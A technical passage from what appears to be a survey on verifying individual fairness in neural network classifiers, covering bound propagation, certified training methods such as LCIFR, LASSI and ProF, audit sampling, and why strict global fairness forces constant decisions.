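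The certificate covers only people inside the region. If people count as similar when their ages differ by at most four years, a certificate for a 40-year-old covers people aged 36 to 44. It does not cover a 47-year-old, who is similar to the 44-year-old but not to the 40-year-old.

### Bound propagation by hand

Ma and colleagues illustrate bound propagation with a network small enough to work through on paper. Its inputs are a sensitive attribute x₁, between 0 and 8, and an ordinary feature x₂. It computes

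h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂),
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂),
y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂,

and we can suppose that it approves a loan if y is at least 0. An applicant with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0 has h₁ = h₂ = 4 and y = 0.2, so the network approves. Comparable people may have any value of x₁ and a value of x₂ between −1 and 1. Bound propagation carries these two intervals through the network:

1. Since 6x₂ lies between −6 and 6, both x₁ + 6x₂ and x₁ − 6x₂ lie between −6 and 14.
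2. After the ReLU units, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 14.
3. The output y therefore lies between 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 and 1.

The final interval contains both values that mean approval and values that mean refusal, so there is no certificate. This is correct here, because the network refuses a comparable person with x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 1, who has h₁ = 14, h₂ = 2 and y = −0.6.

But the lower limit of −1.8 is much too low. The lowest output that any comparable person can get is −0.6. An output of −1.8 would require h₁ and h₂ to both be 14, and x₂ would then have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The intervals allow this because they don't record that both units receive the same x₂.

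With bounds this loose, interval propagation can fail to prove that a fair decision is fair. If the constant in the last layer were 2 instead of 1, every output would rise by 1. The true range would be 0.4 to 2, so the network would approve everyone in the region. But interval propagation would give −0.8 to 2, so it could not prove this.

This is a general weakness of intervals. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a valid robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They also show that when nine or more points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval analysis cannot prove any network with one hidden layer robust to changes of 0.5 around all of them, although some such networks are robust. They note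 that for networks trained in the ordinary way, verification succeeds on only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

One can get tighter limits by carrying linear formulas through the network instead of numbers. A ReLU unit whose input z lies between −6 and 14 never outputs more than 0.7z + 4.2, the straight line that joins its outputs at the two ends. Applying this to h₁ and h₂ and adding the results makes x₂ cancel out:

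h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.4x₁ + 8.4 ≤ 19.6.

The lower limit on y rises from −1.8 to −0.96. With the constant 2 it becomes 0.04, which is just enough for a certificate.

Tighter formulas help only up to a point. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) studies methods that enclose the outputs of many units jointly in a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. In one example, the first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points must also contain the midpoint, where the rest of the network has its lowest value. These methods therefore cannot prove a lower limit above 0, although the true minimum is 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large in other networks.

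They also show that dividing the input region into smaller pieces can remove the error entirely. In the small lending network, cutting the range of x₂ into slices of width w and propagating intervals for each slice gives a lower limit of −0.6 − 0.6w. Twenty slices of width 0.1 give −0.66, close to the true limit of −0.6. But dividing ten features this finely would produce about ten trillion boxes.

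The other exact approach is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which gives each ReLU unit a variable i that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, its output v must satisfy

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·i, v ≤ z − l(1 − i).

These conditions force v to equal z when i = 1 and 0 when i = 0. A solver then finds the exact minimum, −0.6. In the worst case, each additional unit of this kind doubles the number of combinations to check.

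### LCIFR: a guarantee in two halves

Zhang and Sun point out that verifying a network does not make it fairer. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) instead introduces LCIFR, a method that trains a model so that certificates are easier to obtain. LCIFR divides the work among three parties. A data regulator defines who counts as similar. A data producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's record into a short list of numbers called the latent representation. A data consumer, such as a lender, trains a classifier on these lists and does not need to know the definition of similarity.

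The regulator writes the definition of similarity as a logical formula. For example, two people may be similar if all their categorical features except race are equal and each numerical feature differs by at most ε. Formulas can also contain alternatives. One used with the Adult dataset allows a larger age difference between two people over 37 (5.26 years) than between two people under 37 (2.63 years). Under another, a white law student and a non-white law student are similar if their grade ranks within their own groups differ by less than 24, even if their grades are far apart.

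The producer trains the encoder g so that for all similar x and x′

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖∞ ≤ r₀,

where the left side is the largest difference in any one latent number and r₀ is a target agreed with the consumer. As in other adversarial training, a gradient search looks for a similar person whose representation is too far away, and the encoder is then adjusted to bring the two closer. A second term in the training loss keeps the representation useful for predicting the correct label.

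Categorical features need special treatment in this search. Race, for example, is encoded as one number per category, with 1 for the person's own race and 0 for each of the others. If the search could change each number by at most 0.3, the person's own race would always have the largest number. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let the search use any fractions that add up to 1, such as 0.2 for one race and 0.8 for another. The later proof allows only whole categories.

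Training gives no guarantee that the target holds for a particular applicant x, so the proof starts afresh:

1. The producer encodes the formula and the encoder as a MILP, and computes the largest latent distance r between x and anyone similar to x.
2. The producer sends the consumer r and the applicant's representation z = g(x).
3. The consumer uses a second MILP to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within distance r of z.

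The first proof shows that every similar person lies within distance r of z, and the second shows that everyone within that distance gets the same decision. Together they prove that the whole system treats the applicant and all similar people alike.

Suppose an applicant's latent numbers are z = (0.5, 0.2) and the lender approves if 2z₁ − z₂ is positive. The applicant's score is 0.8, and moving both numbers by up to r can lower it by at most 3r. If r is 0.2, the score stays at or above 0.2 and the applicant gets a certificate. If r is 0.3, the lowest score in the box is −0.1 and the proof fails, even though the people similar to the applicant may all be in a part of the box where the score is positive. The share of people with certificates is therefore a lower limit on the share whom the model treats fairly.

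The table gives results for the definition that combines both kinds of change. Under this definition, certain categorical features may take any value, and each numerical feature may differ by up to 0.3 standard deviations, or about four years of age in Adult. The categorical features that may take any value are sex in Adult and German, race in COMPAS, the state in Crime, sex and age in Health, and race and sex in Law School. "Ordinary" means the same model trained without the fairness term.

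| Dataset | Test points | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LCIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15,060 | 83.3% | 81.3% | 47.5% | 97.6% |
| COMPAS | 1,056 | 65.6% | 63.7% | 30.9% | 75.6% |
| Crime | 399 | 84.4% | 81.5% | 6.2% | 63.3% |
| German | 200 | 76.0% | 70.0% | 68.0% | 95.5% |
| Health | 43,683 | 80.7% | 80.7% | 24.7% | 97.3% |
| Law School | 17,205 | 84.4% | 84.5% | 11.6% | 28.9% |

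When only sex could change, LCIFR certified 100% of the Adult test points and reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The ordinary model already reached 79.9% certification under this easier definition.

The German result is weaker than it looks, because LCIFR's balanced accuracy is 49.8%, no better than guessing. Its ordinary accuracy is 70%, slightly below the 71% that would come from labelling every applicant a good credit risk. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer is always fair, so certified shares mean little without balanced accuracy. On Adult, balanced accuracy fell from 74.7% to 70.8%, about twice the fall in ordinary accuracy.

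The same trade-off between certification and accuracy appears when other consumers reuse a representation. Ruoss and colleagues trained one on the Health data without five medical labels, then trained classifiers to predict each label from it. Across the five tasks, a higher certified share always came with lower balanced accuracy, ranging from 86.1% certified with 70.8% accuracy to 98.4% certified with 56.0% accuracy.

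These models are small, with at most one hidden layer of 20 units in the encoder and a logistic regression as the classifier. Certifying one person took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds on average, fast enough to check new applicants when they apply. With 200 hidden units on Adult, under a definition that lets only the numerical features vary, the exact solver certified 92.6% of people but took 31.9 seconds per person. A looser linear version certified 91.4% in 1.13 seconds per person.

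Each LCIFR certificate covers one specific person and everyone who counts as similar to that person under the regulator's formula, including people who appear in no dataset. The 2.4% of Adult test points without a certificate may or may not receive unfair decisions. The certificates rely on the producer to apply the regulator's formula honestly, because the consumer never sees the formula.

### LASSI: similar faces

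Formulas over input features don't work for photographs, because no simple rule about pixels describes the same face with paler skin. Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations*, define similarity with Glow, a generative model that converts an image into a list of numbers and can convert the list back into exactly the same image. Their method, LASSI, averages these lists for faces with pale skin and for faces without it, and takes the difference between the averages as a direction a. If z is the list for a photograph, the similar faces are the images that Glow produces from

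z + t·a, for all t between −ε and ε.

In Glow's latent space this is a straight line segment, although the corresponding images follow a complicated curve in pixel space.

Another network, R, turns each point on the segment into a representation. During training, LASSI samples random points from the segment, finds the one whose representation is furthest from the original's, and adjusts R to reduce that distance. Random sampling works well because the segment has only one dimension.

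The networks are too large for a MILP, so the certificate uses noise. *Center smoothing* adds random noise to t many times and finds a small ball that contains at least half of the resulting representations. The centre of the ball becomes the smoothed representation. The method then calculates an upper bound d₁ on the distance between the original's smoothed representation and that of any similar face. Randomized smoothing of the classifier gives a radius d₂ within which the most common answer under noise stays the same. If d₁ is less than d₂, the image gets a certificate.

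Both distances are estimated from random samples, 10,000 for the representation and 100,000 for the classifier, so either can be wrong. Peychev and colleagues limit the error probabilities to 1% and 0.1%, so the probability that random sampling leads to a false certificate for a given image is at most 1.1%. Among 312 images, that allows an average of about three false certificates.

They tested LASSI on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and on FairFace, whose photographs are balanced by race. Each certificate took up to six seconds, so they checked only 312 test images from CelebA and 343 from FairFace.

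| Task and sensitive attribute | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LASSI | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: smiling; pale skin | 86.3% | 85.9% | 0.6% | 98.0% |
| CelebA: smiling; heavy make-up | 86.3% | 85.6% | 0.4% | 91.3% |
| CelebA: smiling; pale skin, youth and blond hair together | 86.2% | 85.5% | 0.0% | 86.5% |
| CelebA: earrings; pale skin | 81.3% | 85.0% | 24.3% | 98.5% |
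| FairFace: under or over 30; race | 69.0% | 72.0% | 5.7% | 95.0% |
| FairFace: nine age groups; race | 42.2% | 41.5% | 0.0% | 65.9% |

The loss of accuracy looks negligible because the ordinary model in this comparison also classifies Glow's output and uses smoothing. ResNet-18, a standard image network that works directly on the photographs, recognised smiles with 90.9% accuracy and earrings with 88.2%. The models certified for fairness on pale skin were about 5 and 3 percentage points less accurate, respectively.

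The gain in fairness is also smaller than the gain in certificates. For smiles and pale skin, the ordinary model had certificates for only 0.6% of images, but for 78.4% it gave the same answer at both ends of the segment as at the original. The share of images it treated fairly lies between these figures. For LASSI the figures are 98.0% and 99.6%, so the main effect of training may have been to make fairness provable.

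The certified share also depends heavily on how similarity is defined. When the direction for pale skin was computed in two other ways, the ordinary model's share was 34.0% with one and 89.0% with the other, instead of 0.6%. With larger images, 128 by 128 pixels instead of 64 by 64, LASSI's certified share for smiles and pale skin fell to 70.6%.

A LASSI certificate covers one photograph and the faces that Glow generates along the chosen segment. It does not cover faces off the segment, even those a human would call similar. CelebA has no photographs of the same person with different skin colours, so Peychev and colleagues tested this gap on computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, each available from 15 angles. LASSI certified 81.3% of 300 test images. Its answers differed among the 15 true views for 0.3% of the images, and it had certified none of those views. This is encouraging,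 but a generative model captures the angle of a simple object much more easily than a person's race or age.

### ProF: repairing a network around chosen points

The third method, ProF, modifies an already trained network. Ma and colleagues presented it at a software engineering conference in November 2025. It takes a *repair set* of 100 people drawn at random from the training data and makes the network provably fair around each of them.

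ProF's first step works on the features, which are the outputs of the last hidden layer. For each person in the repair set, bound propagation computes an interval for each feature that contains its value for all similar people. In the small lending network, both intervals run from 0 to 14. ProF adjusts the weights of the earlier layers by gradient descent to shrink these intervals, while an ordinary loss on up to 500 training examples preserves accuracy. If the intervals shrank to single points, all similar people would have identical features and get the same decision. Some width remains in practice, so this step alone does not guarantee that they do.

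The second step changes the last layer as little as possible so that all similar people around each repair point fall on the same side of the cut-off. In the lending network, this means keeping 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂ from going negative. The intervals allow h₁ and h₂ to both reach 14, so a repair that held for the whole box would have to change the two weights from −0.1 to about −0.036. The linear formulas from earlier limit h₁ + h₂ to 19.6, so changing the weights to −0.051 is enough. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 16, which would require changing them only to −0.0625. Looser bounds therefore force larger changes, and Ma and colleagues found that repairs based on plain intervals lowered accuracy more.

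The smallest change is hard to find because the unknown weights multiply the unknown features. Duality, a standard result about linear programs, replaces the worst case over the features with an equivalent problem without this product. The result is a MILP with one yes-or-no variable per repair point, which decides whether that point's group is approved or refused. The number of these variables does not depend on the size of the network. A solution always exists, because setting all the last layer's weights to zero would give everyone the same answer. This is why the program minimises the change.

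The theorem guarantees that, for each of the 100 repair points, everyone similar to that person gets the same decision. If similar people can differ only in sex, and the data record two sexes, the guarantee covers at most 200 records, namely the 100 people and their counterparts of the other sex. None of the repair points comes from the test set.

ProF's results beyond these records are measured rather than proved. Ma and colleagues tested nine combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They tried every value of the attribute for each input and counted the inputs for which changing only that attribute changed the decision. The table gives the averages. The best baseline is GRFT, an earlier repair method that trains a network to give discriminatory pairs similar outputs.

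| Inputs checked | Discriminatory before repair | After GRFT | After ProF | Reduction, GRFT | Reduction, ProF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 repair points | 9.22% | 2.78% | 0% | 69.88% | 100% |
| The full dataset | 10.56% | 3.02% | 0.43% | 71.44% | 95.93% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 1.31% | 0.33% | 72.67% | 93.16% |

Only the zero in the first row follows from the theorem. The 95.93% was measured partly on data the network had already seen, because the full dataset includes the repair points and the rest of the training data. The 93.16% comes from a random sample, although Ma and colleagues describe it as an improvement on the entire input space. It estimates how much rarer discrimination has become but does not show where the remaining cases are. Both figures are reductions in discrimination relative to the unrepaired network, not the share of people the network treats fairly.

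The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points. When similar people could differ in two sensitive attributes at once, the reductions were 92.97% on the full datasets and 89.67% on random inputs.

Targeted searches still found discrimination after the repair. Ma and colleagues ran four testing tools, including the gradient search ADF, on the networks before and after it. On average the tools found between 5% and 16% as many discriminatory inputs as before, but for race in the Adult data one of them still found 74% as many. In the Adult dataset itself, 1.48% of the records, or about 720 people, would still get a different decision after ProF if only their race were different, compared with 0.64% after GRFT.

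## Why does fairness at the test points not extend to every input?

With enough computing time, a lender might certify pointwise fairness for every person in its test data. This would still not show global fairness, which covers every pair of similar inputs. *REGLO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines global robustness as local robustness at every point in an input region. The region has infinitely many points, so a finite test set cannot include them all.

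### How much of the space the certificates cover

Suppose each person has ten features, all scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a certificate covers everyone whose features each differ by at most 0.05 from those of the person tested. The certificate then covers a box with sides of length 0.1, which is 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth, of the space. Even 45,000 such boxes, about the number of people in the Adult dataset, would fill at most 0.00045% of the space. With two features instead of ten, 100 boxes could cover the whole space.

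This is why Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, write that local guarantees cover the input space only sparsely. Doubling the radius to 0.1 multiplies each box's volume by 1,024, but 45,000 boxes of that size still fill less than half a percent of the space. Zhang and Sun add that forcing ε to be large rarely works in practice. A larger ε also counts less similar inputs as "similar".

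If only the applicant's sex may change, and it has two possible values, we can count records instead of volume. Each certificate covers two records, so the 45,000 certificates cover at most 90,000, about 1% of the possible records in even the smallest of Du and Chen's eight datasets.

Even 0.00045% is an overestimate, because a certificate compares the people in the box only with the person at its centre, not with everyone similar to them.

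Most of the ten-dimensional cube consists of combinations that no applicant will ever have, so one could object that only the regions that matter need verifying. But according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), these "relevant" regions have no formal definition, so researchers use the regions around test points as a stand-in. Whether unlikely inputs matter at all is also disputed.

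### What a random sample shows

We can learn more about future applicants from a random sample than the volumes suggest. Suppose a share p of all applicants have a violation, meaning v(x) is greater than δ. If an auditor draws n applicants at random, the probability that none has a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. An auditor who finds no violation can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that p is at most about 3/n.

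For 6,512 applicants, the limit is 0.046%, so up to 460 in every million applicants could still have a violation.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. In that case n is the size of the subgroup, so if only 60 of the 6,512 applicants belong to a particular minority, the limit for that minority is 3/60, or 5%.

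The rule assumes that the auditor can prove there is no violation at each sampled point, which takes a certificate and not just a failed attack. It also assumes that the lender fixed the classifier before the auditor drew the sample, and that future applicants come from the same population as the sample.

The last assumption can easily fail. The original toy lender approves an applicant if x + 0.4s is at least 5. Suppose none of its current applicants has an income between 4.6 and 5. An audit that changes only s for these applicants will find no violation, however many it tests. If the lender then opens a branch in a town where 30% of applicants have such incomes, its decisions will depend on s for those applicants.

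An auditor who only compares the sampled people with each other learns less. Suppose 45,000 people are spread evenly over the ten-dimensional cube. The probability that two random people are within 0.05 of each other on every feature is about 8 in 100 billion. The 45,000 people form about a billion pairs, so the expected number of similar pairs is 0.08. Even if a classifier treated every similar pair in the space differently, this audit would probably find nothing. Real people cluster, so real datasets contain more similar pairs, but they can still have few in sparsely populated regions.

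Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, studied which kind of fairness carries over from a sample to the population. They found that perfect fairness, with no exceptions, generally does not. An approximate version does. It requires that, for all but a small share of random pairs,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + a small slack.

If a classifier satisfies this fairness condition on a large enough random sample, it very probably satisfies it on the population too, with a slightly larger share of exceptions and slightly more slack. The result holds for all classifiers in a sufficiently simple class at once, so it covers a classifier trained on that same sample. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of each of these two increases, so halving both requires 16 times as many people.

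Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that this guarantee does not protect particular individuals or small groups. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm that guarantees perfect fairness can do much better than guessing on a certain learning task, even though a simple, perfectly fair and perfectly accurate classifier exists for it.

### When the test points are known in advance

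Anyone who knows the audit set can build a classifier that is fair there and unfair elsewhere. They can take any unfair classifier and substitute fair decisions only for applicants within ε of someone in the audit set.

The five applicants in the earlier example have incomes of 1.2, 3.8, 4.4, 5.3 and 7.9. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the lender approves an applicant whose income is within 0.1 of one of these only if the income is at least 5. For every other applicant, it approves if s is 1 and refuses if s is 0. All five applicants can get a valid certificate of pointwise fairness, but the intervals around their incomes cover only a tenth of the income range. In the other nine tenths, s alone determines the decision.

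Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, prove a related result for the gap in approval rates between two groups. After an audit, a company can still change its decisions about people who weren't audited, and a larger audit set reduces the possible changes but does not eliminate them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, the company approves half of each, and the auditor checks 200 people. By their formula, the company can still widen the gap from 0 to at least 80 percentage points.

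The remedy is to hide the audit set from the company. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a protocol that stops the company from tailoring its answers to it.

The same problem can arise without any intent to deceive. For example, SenSR became fairer on the test names after training on them, but less fair elsewhere.

### Why strict fairness everywhere forces a constant decision

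A classifier could still be fair at every input, even if results at the test points cannot prove it. But for yes-or-no decisions based on continuous features, strict global fairness is possible only if everyone gets the same decision.

Suppose that any two inputs can be linked by a chain in which each input is within ε of the next. Suppose also that f is strictly fair, so that f(x) = f(x′) whenever d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Then f is constant:

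1. Take any two inputs x and y, and a chain z₀, z₁, …, zₖ that starts at x and ends at y.
2. Each input in the chain is within ε of the next, so f(z₀) = f(z₁), f(z₁) = f(z₂), and so on up to f(zₖ).
3. Therefore f(x) = f(y).

Such a chain exists whenever the features are continuous and every point on the straight line between two inputs is also a possible input. Under a weighted ℓp distance, each of k equal steps along the line has length d(x, y)/k, which is at most ε if k is large enough. For incomes from 0 to 10 and ε = 0.1, 100 steps are enough.

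In the running example without s, the cut-off of 5 separates similar applicants with incomes of 4.95 and 5.05. With ε = 0.01, it still separates similar applicants with incomes of 4.995 and 5.005. A different cut-off would separate other similar applicants instead.

Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition leads to the same conclusion, however much one relaxes its slope. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, consider the condition

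|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) + β

for inputs that form a convex set. They prove that if f always gives the same input the same yes-or-no decision and is not constant, it violates the condition for every L and every β below 1. Somewhere on the boundary between approval and refusal, two inputs with different decisions are less than (1 − β)/L apart.

The number of people affected depends on ε and the number of features. For the lender without s, when ε = 0.1, everyone with an income from 4.9 up to 5.1 (2% of the income range) has a similar person with the opposite decision. Suppose instead that a classifier uses ten features between 0 and 1 and approves if they add up to at least 5. If each feature can change by up to 0.05, the sum can change by up to 0.5, so about 40% of the inputs, by volume, have a similar input with the opposite decision.

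A model can have certificates at almost all test points and still violate strict global fairness. LCIFR certified 97.6% of the Adult test points under a definition of similarity that lets each numerical feature vary by 0.3 standard deviations. If we treat those features as continuous, and the model's decisions depend on any of them, the chain argument shows that some pair of similar inputs gets different decisions.

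The argument fails where the chain of similar people has a gap. If similar people must have the same occupation, no chain links a nurse to a plumber, so the decision may depend on occupation but not on income. Gaps can also appear if we consider only real people. For example, if nobody has an income between 4.9 and 5.1, the cut-off of 5 treats all similar applicants alike. Test sets have many such gaps because they contain few people.

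Anyone who wants to prove fairness for the whole input space therefore has to require something weaker than identical decisions for all similar inputs.

### Changing only the sensitive attributes

Dependency fairness avoids the problem by counting two people as similar only if they have the same ordinary features. Along a chain of similar people, s can then change but income cannot. The decision must be the same for s = 0 and s = 1 at each income, but it may vary with income in any way. The lender that does not use s satisfies this at every input.

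It does so only because people with even slightly different incomes don't count as similar. If similar people can differ in income at all, even by 0.0001, the chain argument applies again.

The drawback of this solution is its weaker notion of fairness, which Boetius and Leue call "overly simplistic" because withholding the sensitive attribute from the network is enough to satisfy it.

### Comparing scores

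If the classifier outputs a score, similar people can get slightly different scores, and the chain argument gives a lower limit on the tolerance δ. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as income goes from 0 to 10, and ε is 0.1. A chain of 100 steps links an income of 0 to an income of 10, and the score can change by at most δ at each step, so 100δ must be at least 1 and δ at least 0.01.

The score x/10 achieves exactly this value. A classifier that separates applicants more sharply needs a larger tolerance. If the score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between incomes of 4.5 and 5.5, that part of the chain has only ten steps, so δ must be at least 0.08.

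Adding features doesn't necessarily allow a smaller δ. Suppose ten features each run from 0 to 1, and all of them may change by 0.05 in a single step. Then it takes 20 steps to go from the lowest value of every feature to the highest. If the score rises from 0 to 1 between these two inputs, δ must be at least 0.05, the same as with one feature.

A tolerance on scores also does not protect the final decision. With the score x/10 and a cut-off of 0.5, the lender still approves only one of the applicants with incomes of 4.95 and 5.05. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) use a related approach that applies the requirement only where the classifier is confident.

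### Refusing to answer near the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give an image classifier an extra answer, ⊥, for declining to classify an input. They call the classifier globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same answer or at least one of them gets ⊥. A classifier that always answers ⊥ meets this definition, so they also measure how often the classifier gives a correct answer.

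The network computes a score yᵢ for each class i. Let Kᵢ be an upper limit on how fast yᵢ can change with distance anywhere in the input space. If class j has the highest score, the answer ⊥ gets the score

max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

This is the highest score that any other class could reach within distance ε, plus the most that yⱼ could fall over the same distance. The network outputs j only if yⱼ exceeds this sum. Then no input within ε can have a different highest-scoring class, so the original network is locally robust at that point.

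Leino and colleagues make the network globally robust for ε by building it with ε/2, so it gives an answer other than ⊥ only where the original network gives that same answer for every input within ε/2. Suppose two inputs within ε of each other both get an answer other than ⊥. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each, so the original network must give the midpoint the same answer as both inputs. The two answers are therefore equal.

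For the lender without s, let the score for approval be x − 5 and the score for refusal 5 − x. Both change at a rate of at most 1, so K is 1 for each. With ε/2 = 0.05, the lender approves only if x − 5 > 5 − x + 0.1, which means the income is above 5.05. It refuses only if the income is below 4.95, so no approved applicant is within 0.1 of a refused one.

The method depends on small values of K. Leino and colleagues obtain an upper bound on K by multiplying bounds for the individual layers. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the result was more than ten million, so the network would almost always answer ⊥. Training with the extra answer reduced the bound to 15.8. The trained network classified 77.0% of the test images correctly, and 58.4% both correctly and with a certificate. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 95.7% of the test images were both correctly classified and certified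 for changes of up to 0.3 in Euclidean distance.

They also prove that, for any finite set of points that can be certified with a separate local limit on the classifier's slope at each point, another classifier gives the same answers at those points and can be certified with a single global limit. Using a global limit therefore need not reduce the number of test points that can be certified. But the theorem only shows that such a classifier exists, and training may not find it.

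None of these experiments concerns fairness, and the method is difficult to apply to people. If the metric gives the sensitive attribute s zero weight, two people who differ only in s are at distance 0. If their scores differ, no finite Lipschitz constant K exists. To have one, the network would have to ignore s or combine its outputs for all values of s.

The other difficulty is that applicants who get no answer (⊥) may end up being treated differently from similar applicants. Leino and colleagues hope that only unrealistic images will get ⊥, but a loan applicant with an income of 4.96 is realistic. If the lender sends her to a loan officer who approves her, she gets the loan while an applicant with an income of 4.94 is automatically refused. The definition allows this because it counts ⊥ as compatible with every answer. If we treat ⊥ as a third outcome, which must also be the same for similar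 people, the chain argument applies again and everyone must get the same outcome.

### Deciding partly by chance

Dwork and colleagues' definition allows a classifier to make decisions partly at random, so the probability of approval can rise gradually. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) study such classifiers when applicants can improve their features at a cost to gain approval.

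Suppose the cut-off for a loan is an income of 5, and a loan is worth the effort of raising one's income by at most 0.5. Everyone with an income of at least 4.5 then either qualifies already or makes the effort to reach 5. Someone with an income of 4.49 does not try and gets no loan, so the jump in outcomes has moved from 5 to 4.5. Effort also jumps at 4.5, because an applicant with that income puts in as much effort as the loan is worth, while one with 4.49 puts in none.

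Zuo and Khalili prove that with a fixed cut-off, neither the outcomes nor the costs satisfy a Lipschitz condition with any constant. Their proof assumes that the score used for the decision changes at least in proportion to the distance between two people. A continuous score can do this only if there is effectively a single feature. The chain argument doesn't need this assumption.

They draw the cut-off at random from a distribution without spikes. Two applicants get different decisions under the same draw only if the cut-off falls between their scores. The probability of that is at most the distribution's highest density times the difference between the scores. In the toy example without strategic behaviour, a cut-off drawn evenly between 4 and 6 has density 0.5, so applicants with incomes of 4.95 and 5.05 have approval probabilities of 47.5% and 52.5%. Drawing it from the whole range, 0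 to 10, would reduce the difference to 1 percentage point, the smallest that the chain argument allows, but someone with an income of 1 would get a loan 10% of the time.

A linear program finds the distribution with the fewest errors for a given limit on the density. Zuo and Khalili tested it on credit scores and on law students' chances of passing the bar exam. For each pair of people in the data, they divided the difference in expected outcome by the distance between the two people, and they used the largest ratio as their measure of unfairness. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, where 1 is the best value.

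| Dataset and cut-off | Largest ratio | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scores, fixed | 4.421 | 0.986 |
| Credit scores, random with the strictest limit | 0.100 | 0.975 |
| Law School, fixed | 3.164 | 0.680 |
| Law School, random with the loosest limit | 0.561 | 0.587 |
| Law School, random with the strictest limit | 0.175 | 0.545 |

Fairness measured at the test points may not hold for every input, as the figures for the fixed cut-offs illustrate. According to the theorem, the ratio for a fixed cut-off has no upper limit over the whole input space. The values of 4.421 and 3.164 reflect only how close together the nearest people with different decisions were in the data.

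Randomness also has drawbacks. Wu and colleagues point out that the same person may get different decisions on different occasions, and that someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed. Similar people also often get different decisions. If the lender draws a separate cut-off between 4 and 6 for each applicant, applicants with incomes of 4.95 and 5.05 get different decisions about half the time, even though their chances of approval differ by only 5 percentage points.

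Using one random cut-off for everyone reduces this to 5% of the time. Wu and colleagues prove that a single shared cut-off preserves the fairness of the original probabilities. But once the lender has drawn the cut-off, the classifier has a fixed boundary. If the draw is 5.3, applicants with incomes of 5.25 and 5.35 will get different decisions every time.

They also propose a compromise that tends to give nearby people the same random cut-off and distant people separate ones. In their example, a randomly drawn classifier has at least a 75% chance of giving the same decision to at least 76% of the pairs of people within a distance of 0.05 of each other. Even then, up to 24% of those pairs may get different decisions.

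## Can fairness be verified for the whole input space?

Across the whole input space, a classifier can satisfy dependency fairness, or keep the scores of similar people within a tolerance δ of each other, without making the same decision for everyone. A global verifier tries to prove such a requirement for all similar pairs or find a pair that violates it.

### Two unknown people instead of one

A robustness verifier starts from a known input, such as a photograph, but a verifier for global fairness has to cover every pair of similar people, so neither input is known in advance. Suppose the score is f(x) = x for incomes from 0 to 10, and two people count as similar if their incomes, x and x′, differ by at most 0.1. Their scores then also differ by at most 0.1. But a method that bounds each score separately shows only that both lie between 0 and 10, so it can't rule out a difference of 10.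 Getting the correct bound of 0.1 requires tracking the difference x − x′, which is always between −0.1 and 0.1.

Cutting the income range into slices helps a little. If x lies in a slice of width 0.1, then x′ is at most 0.1 outside that slice, and separate bounds give a difference of at most 0.2. But this takes 100 slices for one feature and 10²⁰ boxes for ten features.

*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) points out that if a robustness verifier's region were extended to cover the whole input space, the verifier would have to prove that everyone gets the same decision.

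Most global verifiers therefore analyse two copies of the network side by side. One copy receives x, the other receives x′, and extra conditions relate the two inputs. Computer scientists call global fairness a *hyperproperty* because a violation can only be shown by comparing two runs of a program.

The second copy of the network makes the problem much harder. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) counts two cases for every ReLU unit, on and off, so a network with 20 units has about a million combinations and two copies of it have about a trillion. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) notes that finding a violating pair is NP-hard in general, so a method that was fast for every network would also give fast solutions to many scheduling and routing problems that have no known fast solution. A particular network can still be easier than this worst case, for instance if most of its units stay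 on or stay off throughout the input space.

### A mixed-integer program for every pair

Benussi and colleagues look for the largest possible difference in output,

δ_max = max |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x and x′ in X with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

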